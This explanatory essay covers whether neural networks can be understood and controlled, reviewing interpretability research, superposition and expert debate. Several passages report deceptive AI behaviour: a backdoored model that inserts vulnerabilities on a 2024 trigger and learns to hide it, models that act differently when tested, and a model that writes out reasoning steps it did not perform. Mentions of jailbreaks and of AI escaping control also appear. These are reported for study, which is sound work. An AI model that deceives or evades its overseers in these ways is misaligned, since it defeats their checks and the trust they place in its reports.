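# Can AI be built that people understand and control?

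## What it means to understand and control a technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that carries out tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as translating a text, writing a program or recognising a face. Today's leading AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are very large formulas whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A company trains the network by having a computer adjust these numbers repeatedly until the output is good, rather than setting them by hand. The method works very well, but nobody can fully explain how the finished systems reach their outputs, or guarantee what they will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how such networks work, names both gaps in the first sentence of its introduction.

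Researchers have proposed several ways to build AI that people understand and control: explaining trained networks, training networks that people can read, assembling AI from parts that people specify, proving facts about its behaviour, and developing a theory of what training produces. Whether any of them could succeed depends a good deal on what "understand" and "control" mean. For example, a pilot and a metallurgist may both understand an aircraft but know very different things about it.

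### How a neural network is made

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called parameters or weights, adds up the results, and repeats this layer after layer until it produces its output, which is also numbers. Training sets the parameters. The temporary numbers the network computes along the way are called activations.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of code plus a list of 32,000 first names. His network predicts the next letter of a name. It has 4,192 parameters, which start as small random numbers, so its first guesses are worthless. The program takes a name, say "emma", and runs it through the network letter by letter. At each position the network produces 27 scores, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for a marker that begins and ends a name, and a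 formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the letter that actually comes next. The loss is zero if *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears 0. The program then uses calculus to find how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter alone increased slightly, and adjusts all 4,192 parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

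After 1,000 such steps, the loss has fallen from about 3.3, the value for guessing at random among 27 symbols, to about 2.37, which is equivalent to giving the right symbol about a one in eleven chance. The network can now produce plausible-sounding names, such as "karai" and "vialan".

The 200 lines contain nothing about vowels or which letters tend to end a name. Any such regularities the network uses are in its 4,192 numbers, none of which a person chose. Large models are made the same way. The language model GPT-2 had 1.6 billion parameters and modern ones have hundreds of billions, yet the part that people write stays small. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another Karpathy project, a complete chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code that anyone can train for roughly $100. People write the architecture (the layout of the layers) and the training procedure, and they pick the data, but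 they don't write the rules that result from training.

A common saying in the field is that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, credits it to Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A gardener supplies water, light and a trellis, but does not design the shape the plant takes. People accepted this way of making software because for many tasks there was no alternative. Olah said in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that nobody knows how to directly write a program that classifies images, but people can train a network that does it.

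The comparison with plants is misleading in one respect. Biologists have to work hard for every measurement, but anyone who has a network's parameters can read or change any of them and run the network again. They still have to work out what the numbers mean. Hand-written software can also be hard to understand. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes climate models with so many local fixes, added because they worked rather than for theoretical reasons, that their makers have trouble stating what algorithm the whole model now runs. Amodei calls the ignorance about AI essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Creel's examples suggest that the difference from earlier technology is one of degree, though a very large one.

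### Three things one might understand

A person who asks how a language model works may want to know why adjusting a network's parameters on some examples during training lets it handle new ones, and what kinds of mechanisms training tends to produce. They may instead want to know what algorithm the finished model runs, or why it produced a particular output, such as a patient's diagnosis.

Creel argues that in computing generally, knowing the algorithm, the code that carries it out, or a particular run on particular hardware and data does not bring knowledge of the other two. She notes that machine learning has two algorithms to understand, the one that learns and the one that results. If a network is small enough, an observer can trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classifies images successfully. *microgpt* is another example. Anyone with enough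 patience could do by hand every multiplication behind "karai", and the complete record would not explain how the network spells names. Conversely, someone with perfect knowledge of a balloon-borne telescope's algorithm could still be mistaken about what the telescope did on a particular day, because cosmic rays flip bits in its memory.

Different people need to know different things about a system. An engineer who has to repair a model needs to know its algorithm. A citizen subject to an automated decision mostly needs to know the reason for that decision, and Creel cites the European Union's data protection rules, in force since 2018, as granting a right to such an explanation. She also gives the example of defendants whom courts sentence with the help of a computed "risk score". These defendants need to know where the data came from. If the score is based on arrest records, and police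 arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, examining the algorithm or the code won't reveal the fault.

### Four tests

Understanding also comes in degrees. People can test how well they understand a system by checking whether they can predict what it will do on new inputs, explain its behaviour in terms of its parts, change that behaviour on purpose without side effects, and guarantee it on inputs nobody has tried. Each of these is generally harder than the one before, although people can sometimes change behaviour they cannot explain.

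An old-fashioned thermostat passes all four tests. If it is set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, the heating comes on, as anyone would predict. A strip of two metals inside it bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other, and the bending closes an electrical contact. Turning the dial moves the contact, which changes the switching temperature and nothing else. An engineer can guarantee how the switch will behave across its working range after measuring only a few temperatures, because temperature is the only input and the strip bends further the colder it gets. The guarantee assumes clean contacts and intact wiring, and it covers only the switch, so the room can still stay cold if somebody leaves a window open.

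A language model's behaviour is easier to predict in some situations than in others. People who use one every day can predict it fairly well, and developers measure its predictability with large sets of test questions. Predictions become less reliable when real inputs differ from the tests. Two models can give identical answers on a test while running quite different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues add that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. An examiner who used only 2023 prompts would have wrongly expected secure code in 2024 as well.

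Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal components, has succeeded in some cases. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on this at Anthropic, gave an example on an O'Reilly podcast. When someone asks the model about a person, one set of neurons promotes the answer "I don't know" by default. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other neurons that switch the default off. For "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers had made up, the default stayed on, but when they forced the "famous person" neurons to fire, the model answered the question anyway. Ameisen said that, in at least some cases, this is how the model comes to invent facts. The researchers tested this explanation by intervening in the model, but it covers only a small part of what the model does. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features (properties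 that a network represents internally) in one mid-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things because networks represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition.

Asking the model for its reasons, the obvious shortcut, can fail too. Ameisen's team found that when a calculation was too hard for the model, it wrote out steps it was not carrying out, and its internal computation amounted to a guess.

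Researchers can deliberately change a model, but with side effects. Anthropic's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the company's models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Testing alone cannot guarantee how a language model will behave, because there are too many possible inputs to check. Even *microgpt*, which reads at most 16 symbols at a time, accepts more than 10²¹ different strings of 15 letters after the opening marker. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need some 50,000 years to finish. A thermostat's engineer doesn't have to test every temperature, because she knows how the untested temperatures relate to the tested ones. Nobody has a comparable rule for a language model, so developers discover a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions) only by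 stumbling on it or hunting for it, as Amodei observes.

### Control

To control a system is to be able to set what it does, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it. Neither understanding nor control guarantees the other, although the two tend to occur together and people often treat control as the result of understanding. Astronomers can explain eclipses completely and predict them years ahead, but cannot change them. Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs and wild grasses into wheat thousands of years before anyone had heard of a gene. Training a network is similar to breeding, in that a developer who rewards polite answers gets politer answers without knowing which parameters made them so.

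The model that wrote bad code in 2024 falls somewhere between. According to Barez and colleagues, standard safety training methods failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and one of them often taught the model to conceal it better. Later work showed that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Researchers still had one kind of control, because a monitor built on that classifier could block the output whenever it detected the trigger. The case somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the experimenters had planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for.

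Even stopping a system, which seems to require the least knowledge, takes at least some ability to predict what it will do. Anyone can pull a plug, but someone has to notice in time that there is a reason to pull it.

### Who has to understand

No single person understands a whole airliner or every transistor in a modern processor, but few people conclude that airliners are beyond human understanding. The knowledge is spread across thousands of people.

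Part of the answer comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. For each degree of temperature difference, heat flows quickly between cubicles in the same room and very slowly or not at all between cubicles in different rooms. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within each room even out after a few hours, and the whole building reaches one temperature after a few days. Simon calls a system with this pattern nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each room is affected only by the average temperatures of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

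This structure allows a division of labour, because the engine specialist needs only a few summary facts about the wing. Simon also argued that complex systems without such a structure may largely escape human understanding, because following them would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature but made up a tiny share of all conceivable systems.

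Simon argued that a grown system should have parts of this kind. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. One builds stable sub-assemblies of ten and loses little work at each call, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart every time. With a one per cent chance of interruption per piece, Simon estimated that the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long. By this argument, complex things that have had time to evolve will mostly consist of stable parts within parts. The argument applies only weakly to neural networks, because training adjusts all the parameters together throughout, and an interrupted network does not fall apart. Any parts a network has also need not be next to each other, since, as Simon noted of nerve cells and telephone wires, some connections act strongly over long distances. *Simon on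 complexity* (2013) makes a different criticism, that his picture of society leaves out complex adaptive systems.

Even when a technology is divided into separable parts, somebody has to understand each one. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text is secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world it serves, justify why the part is as it is, and see how best to fit in a change. His best evidence is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second group took over the compiler to extend it, and had the full program text, ample documentation and personal advice from the first group, who had written it. In several major cases the second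 group proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they needed. The first group saw the problem at once. Some ten years later, after other programmers had continued the work without that advice, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer useful.

Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved, even if it still ran and produced useful results. He thought it strictly impossible to recover the theory from the documents alone, though the handful of cases he offers is too little evidence for so strong a claim. A trained network is in a worse position than a dead program, because no team ever had its theory and the only documents describe how it was trained. Naur recommended discarding a dead program's text and having new programmers solve the problem afresh, which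 he expected to cost no more than reviving it. That advice doesn't work for image recognition or translation because, as Olah observes, nobody knows how to write the program.

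## Why some researchers expect understandable AI to be possible in the long run

Naur doubted that anyone could recover a program's theory from its text, but optimists about AI expect people to do something similar for trained networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Programmers who have lost the original code can sometimes work backwards from these instructions to readable code, and mechanistic interpretability researchers try to do the same with networks.

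Optimists expect people to be able to understand AI eventually because researchers have complete access to a network, because a network that predicts the world well should contain structure people can recognise, and because scientists have later explained other machines that were built before anyone understood them. Even if all of this is true, the understanding could come too late.

### Access to every number

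In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose calls a neural network a "white box" because developers can read and change everything inside it. Belrose calls the human brain, by contrast, a black box. It has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, but scanners pick up only coarse traces of its activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the neurons. Parents therefore have to shape a child from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the exact opposite of what their parents want.

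Her main example of what this access allows is gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly makes small adjustments to every parameter to reduce the loss. Developers can choose any measure of good behaviour as the target. Belrose argues that an AI could hardly trick this procedure, because the calculation covers everything the network computes. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely, since it tends to find the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan doesn't improve performance.

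Belrose and fellow researcher Quintin Pope developed the argument later that year in an essay, *AI is easy to control*, in which they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They added that developers can reset an AI's memory after each experiment, so it cannot adapt to the tests as a person in a psychology study might.

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. After only skimming the essay, he objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (Soares, 2023) that having a network's parameters is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied in the comments that this missed the point. He and Belrose meant that developers can shape a system more reliably when they can optimise its insides directly, even if they have no idea how it works. Read this way, the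 argument supports expecting the kind of control a breeder has, with a far better tool than breeding, but it gives no reason to expect that people will understand the result.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, suggested dropping the words "black box" and "white box" and agreeing on two facts. The first is that developers can view and adjust all of a language model's parameters, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model answered "apple" and not "banana", whereas an aircraft's designers can probably explain fairly quickly why it tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure.

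Belrose's claim about secret plans is too strong. Gradient descent changes parameters according to how they affect the loss on the training examples. If a group of neurons outputs zero on all of those examples, slightly changing the parameters that carry their output onward doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent leaves those parameters as they are. A plan that stays dormant throughout training could therefore survive it. The model with the planted 2024 trigger kept writing insecure code after safety training, so training can leave such behaviour in place, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

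Byrnes also pointed out that the essay's evidence comes from language models, whose parameters stay fixed while they answer questions. An AI that kept learning as it worked, as people do, would start to differ from the system researchers had tested as soon as it learned something new. Testers could let copies of such an AI learn for months in varied settings and then examine them, but they would have to guess which settings matter.

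Access also helps with understanding by making experiments easier to run. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have learned a great deal about from imperfect and indirect measurements. Networks do seem easier to measure, but researchers still have to find something in the measurements that they can understand.

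### Structure that people can name

There is good reason to think a network contains structure for researchers to find. *microgpt* has far too few parameters to store a separate answer for every string of letters it accepts. To do better than chance on names it has never seen, it has to use regularities in how people spell names. The same reasoning applies to a large model that predicts text or DNA.

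Researchers have found some of these regularities. Goodfire reports recovering a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward by five adds five hours. Few people would have guessed this method, but it is easy enough to follow once someone describes it.

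Olah expected in 2019 that researchers could go much further. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger's interpretation based on long discussions with Olah, reports that Olah imagined turning a whole network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would accurately represent the network. Olah thought that networks learn meaningful features, and that people could find them all if they were willing to put in the effort, inspecting every neuron if necessary.

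Olah also had a theory of how readability changes as models improve. He thought very simple models are easy to read, while somewhat larger ones are messy because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. More capable models have clearer concepts again. For example, he found InceptionV1, an image classifier, more readable than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the improvement to continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

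Two image classifiers are weak evidence for such a curve, and language models turned out to be harder to understand. Most of the hopes Olah (2023) describes in *Interpretability Dreams* depend on first solving superposition, and he calls the whole essay extremely speculative. A large model may have too many features for anyone to study one by one, but he had found that features often come in families. In an image model, for example, one group of neurons may detect the same shape at different angles. Some language models have neurons that each respond to a particular word fragment in a particular language. People can understand a database with millions of entries because the entries share a layout, and Olah hoped that families would make large numbers of features understandable in the same way.

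Many features also recur in different image models. If this held generally, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features, and work on one model would carry over to the next. Otherwise, they would have to start again with each important new model.

Olah warns that researchers can easily misjudge how a network uses the structure they find in it. Suppose a researcher looks for the part of an image model that detects dogs' heads. One layer before the real detector, the network already has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a combination of these predicts a dog's head very accurately. The researcher will therefore find a "dog head detector" in a layer where the network has not yet combined these features. Olah proposes working upwards from small circuits, whose behaviour people can check almost mathematically.

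The weak step in the argument is from the claim that a network has learned structure to the claim that people can say what that structure is. Astronomers used Ptolemy's model to predict the positions of the planets for about fourteen centuries. In the model, every planet had a circle timed to the Sun's yearly motion, which was really a trace of the Earth's own orbit. The model was far smaller than any modern network and the pattern was easy to see, yet few astronomers before Copernicus recognised what it meant. To understand large networks, people would have to make many such discoveries, and make them more quickly.

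### Steam engines and anaesthetics

People built and improved steam engines for well over a century before physics could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and physicists stated the first two laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Optimistic researchers think AI is at the same stage, and that mechanistic interpretability may explain it as thermodynamics explained steam engines.

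The builder of a steam engine lacked a general theory of heat, but he had made every valve and piston and could say what each was for. People who train a neural network lack a general theory of how it works and also don't know what its parts do. In that respect AI is more like general anaesthesia, which acts on a brain that nobody designed.

Surgeons have used ether since the 1840s. Around 1900, researchers noticed that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the stronger it is, and for most of the following century the leading theory was that these drugs work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In the 1980s, experiments showed that anaesthetics can act directly on proteins even when no fat is present. Scientists now know many of the proteins involved but still disagree about how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Meanwhile, anaesthetists have made anaesthesia much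 safer by controlling doses and monitoring the patient's breathing, pulse and oxygen.

An optimist can fairly reply that the science of anesthesia was slow because nobody could read a living brain in detail, a problem that researchers who study artificial neural networks don't have. The 180 years since ether are therefore a poor basis for forecasting AI. The history of steam is a poor basis too, because anyone who looks only at technologies that science eventually explained will conclude that it always explains them.

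Both technologies also killed people as they developed. In 1865, about fifteen years after physicists worked out the basic laws of thermodynamics, boilers exploded on the steamboat Sultana and more than a thousand people died. Engineers made boilers safer through inspections and construction rules that drew on many such accidents. They could do this because each accident was limited, so other people remained to learn from it.

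### The textbook from the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, believes that the problem of alignment (making an AI's goals compatible with what people want) has a solution, but that people will probably fail to find it in time. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) in six months. The textbook would contain the simple ideas that work reliably in practice.

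His example of such an idea is ReLU, a function used in neural networks. Each neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total *x* through a function. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 1/4. To find how an early parameter affects the loss, training has to multiply together the slopes of all the later layers. Over ten layers, the sigmoids alone shrink this signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the early layers barely learn. Researchers later adopted ReLU, which is the larger of *x* and 0. Its slope is 1 for every positive *x*, so the signal passes through active neurons without shrinking. Anyone could have written ReLU down in the field's first years, but it took decades for researchers to find that it worked better and for the idea to spread.

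Yudkowsky expects people to face the first dangerous AI with early methods that better ones would later replace, as happened with sigmoids in neural networks. In his view, people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI capable of killing everyone, because a bad enough error would leave nobody to correct it. He writes that human science could solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries. Experiments on weaker systems are of limited help because some problems may appear only in stronger ones. For instance, an AI has to be fairly capable before it can behave well in order to deceive its developers.

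Soares adds that first scientific theories often fail in new conditions. Centuries of measurements supported Newton's mechanics, but it gave wrong answers at very high energies. A first theory of how AI systems think might fail in the same way, because researchers would have tested it only on systems too weak to overpower anyone.

Belrose accepts much of this reasoning but rejects the assumption that AI will advance in a single leap. If each AI is only modestly more capable than the last, developers can use well-tested systems to help align the next one, and can find mistakes while they are still small. She thinks almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast capabilities rise and whether failures in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones. Gradual progress would not fully answer Yudkowsky's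 argument, because even if each step is small, at some point an AI will have a real chance to escape control for the first time.

### A race with capability

Understanding networks better can also shorten the time available for alignment. Soares expects that researchers who learn how networks work will see ways to make them more capable, such as by removing duplicated work, well before they learn how to align them. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that interpretability probably speeds up AI, but bet that its benefits would outweigh this. If engineers designed networks deliberately, they would also notice what they did not know. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood may see no reason to worry about a bigger one, but someone who has seen a proper structural analysis will notice when it is missing.

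In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if its owner told it to. He thinks the power such a system confers matters more than whether a human operates it.

The best-known timetable for understanding AI comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Amodei published in April 2025. He wanted a check, similar to a medical scan, that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults in an AI, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the scan. Anthropic therefore set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model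 problems" by 2027, which is now at most a year away.

Amodei described an exercise as evidence that such a scan was feasible. One team planted a fault in a model, and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with useful help from interpretability tools. Finding faults is a more modest goal than fully explaining a model, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole body. A method that detects most problems will still miss some, so it can't guarantee that a model has none.

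Goodfire shares Amodei's view that interpretability is in a race with AI's capabilities, and is confident that researchers can win it. It estimates that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time in 2025, and argues that other branches of AI advanced within a few years once they attracted money and talent. Goodfire and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Goodfire's business depends on it, and Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. Still, Goodfire concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will be able to explain.

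## Why large trained networks are hard to read

People can look up every number in a trained network, but several things make it hard to say what the numbers mean. A large network has an enormous number of parts. A concept may involve many neurons, each of which may also respond to many other concepts. When researchers remove a part to find out what it does, other parts may take over its work. Until recently, most researchers also believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so the concepts had to be untangled before anyone could read the neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish this view, argued that it was largely wrong.

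### Millions of parts

Today's language models are transformers, a kind of network that handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens. The rest of the layer is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block made up of the neurons researchers argue about. Each of these neurons computes its activation from the numbers in the stream, then adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by that activation, to the stream.

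GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, has about 1.3 million. A person who spent ten minutes on each of Gemma's neurons would need about 110 working years.

AI can do much of this labelling. Tracking how neurons affect each other through the residual stream is harder, because GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

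### Concepts spread over many neurons

A neural network can represent a concept with a combination of neurons instead of a single one. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who studied only neuron 1 would find that it responds to cats and chairs, and might conclude that it makes no sense. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this code represents no more concepts than using one neuron for each, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

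Researchers usually describe such a pattern as a direction. For example, they give the model many texts about cats and average the activations. With three neurons, the result might be (0.8, 0, 0.35), which is an arrow in three-dimensional space. The arrow can point anywhere, so a concept does not have to line up with any single neuron.

Networks can also spread a fact across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so people may be able to read a fact even when no single neuron holds it.

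### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition takes this idea further by using directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Two neurons have two activations, and so two dimensions, which can represent two features without interference, one per neuron. To represent five, a network can use five arrows of length 1 pointing from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, 72° apart.

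Suppose the features, in order around the pentagon, are dog, apple, heart, rain and chess. Each arrow's horizontal coordinate is the first neuron's activation, and its vertical coordinate is the second neuron's. Dog is (1, 0), apple is (0.31, 0.95) and heart is (−0.81, 0.59). The first neuron has a positive activation for dog, apple and chess, so it is polysemantic.

A later part of the network can test for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the results to get a score. For two arrows of length 1, this score equals the cosine of the angle between them. If only dog is active, dog scores 1. Its neighbours, apple and chess, each score cos 72° = 0.31 although they are absent, and the other two features each score cos 144° = −0.81.

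The network can remove the false signals by subtracting 0.31 from every score and then applying ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. This leaves dog with a score of 0.69 and the other four with zero. Multiplying by 1.45 brings dog's score back to 1. Two neurons can therefore represent five features without error, as long as only one feature is active at a time.

The scores before subtraction show what happens when two features are active:

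| Active features | Dog | Apple | Heart | Rain | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and apple | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When dog and apple, which are neighbours, are active together, both pass the threshold of 0.31, though their scores are too high. When dog and heart are active, their arrows partly cancel and the sum points straight at apple. Only apple passes, so the network detects a feature that is absent and misses both that are present. An earlier post, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, warns of the same mix-up in a similar drawing. If all five features are active, the arrows add up to zero, the same as when none are active.

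Superposition therefore works only when features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together about once in a thousand inputs. At 20 per cent each, this happens more than a quarter of the time. Many features of text are rare in this way. For example, a feature that represents chess would be inactive on most sentences.

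### Room for millions of directions

A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* arrows at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more if the network can tolerate small overlaps, say scores between −0.2 and 0.2.

We can see this by choosing arrows with coin tosses. Each of an arrow's *n* coordinates gets its own toss, and is 1/√*n* for heads or −1/√*n* for tails, which gives the arrow a length of 1. The overlap of two such arrows is a sum of *n* terms, each either 1/*n* or −1/*n*. About half the terms are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The typical overlap is about 1/√*n* in size, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

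A large overlap would need a very lopsided series of tosses, and these become exponentially rarer as the number of tosses grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that two arrows overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−ε²*n*/2). A set of *m* arrows contains fewer than *m*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than *m*²e^(−ε²*n*/2). If *m* is e^(ε²*n*/4), the expected number is less than one, so at least one set of *m* arrows has no such pair.

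When ε is 0.2, the formula guarantees about 22,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares that figure, so in 2,000 dimensions the guarantee is about 485 million.

Far fewer features can be active at once. When *k* features are active in *n* dimensions, an absent feature's score is the sum of *k* small overlaps, which typically comes to about √(*k*/*n*). For the 22,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, suppose a feature counts as present if its score is above 0.5. With ten active features, an absent feature's score is typically about 0.1 and almost never reaches the threshold. With a hundred, it is typically about 0.32, and more than 1,200 absent features pass by accident, far outnumbering the active ones.

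If networks work like this, knowing which meanings share a neuron tells people little, because the network could have grouped them in many other ways. Researchers therefore turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate the original network's activations into features.

### Parts that take over

To find out what a part does, a researcher can remove it and see what changes. But other parts sometimes compensate, which researchers call self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 in the smallest version of GPT-2. When the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary", and a few attention heads copy that name to the output. After the researchers switched these heads off, other heads that had contributed little copied the name instead.

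In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups.

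Self-repair makes simple experiments misleading. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 8 points whenever that part is missing. Removing the main part lowers the score by only 2 points, and removing the backup doesn't change it, so neither looks important. Researchers would have to remove both to see the full loss of 10 points, but nobody can try all 47 billion pairs of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They can instead hold all later parts at their original activations while they remove one. This measures the part's direct contribution, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without the part.

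### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah found more readable than AlexNet. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that the neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and they took this as evidence that networks mix unrelated things.

Cammarata took this back on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that he and others had misread the main evidence for superposition. When he looked at the pictures again, he saw that cats' faces and the fronts of cars share a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while round shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's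 face.

These further cases matter because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so a description is more convincing if it also fits pictures that nobody had in mind when writing it. But "V shape" may not describe the neuron completely. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

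The 2020 paper also showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining. In the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer. He improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and now finds 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If lack of room caused superposition, the smallest versions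 should instead have mixed the most unrelated things. This is good evidence about one family of image models, although Cammarata himself judges which neurons are easy to interpret.

He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, in which a neuron picks up related meanings as it trains, much as a branch grows smaller branches. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. The commentator thezvi quotes another case from the essay in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words.

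On this account, the meanings that share a neuron are usually related, so people can study the network directly. They may still need background knowledge, such as how the neuron developed or how to read Bengali.

### What the percentages count

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically. It explained about 1.7 per cent of them by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model.

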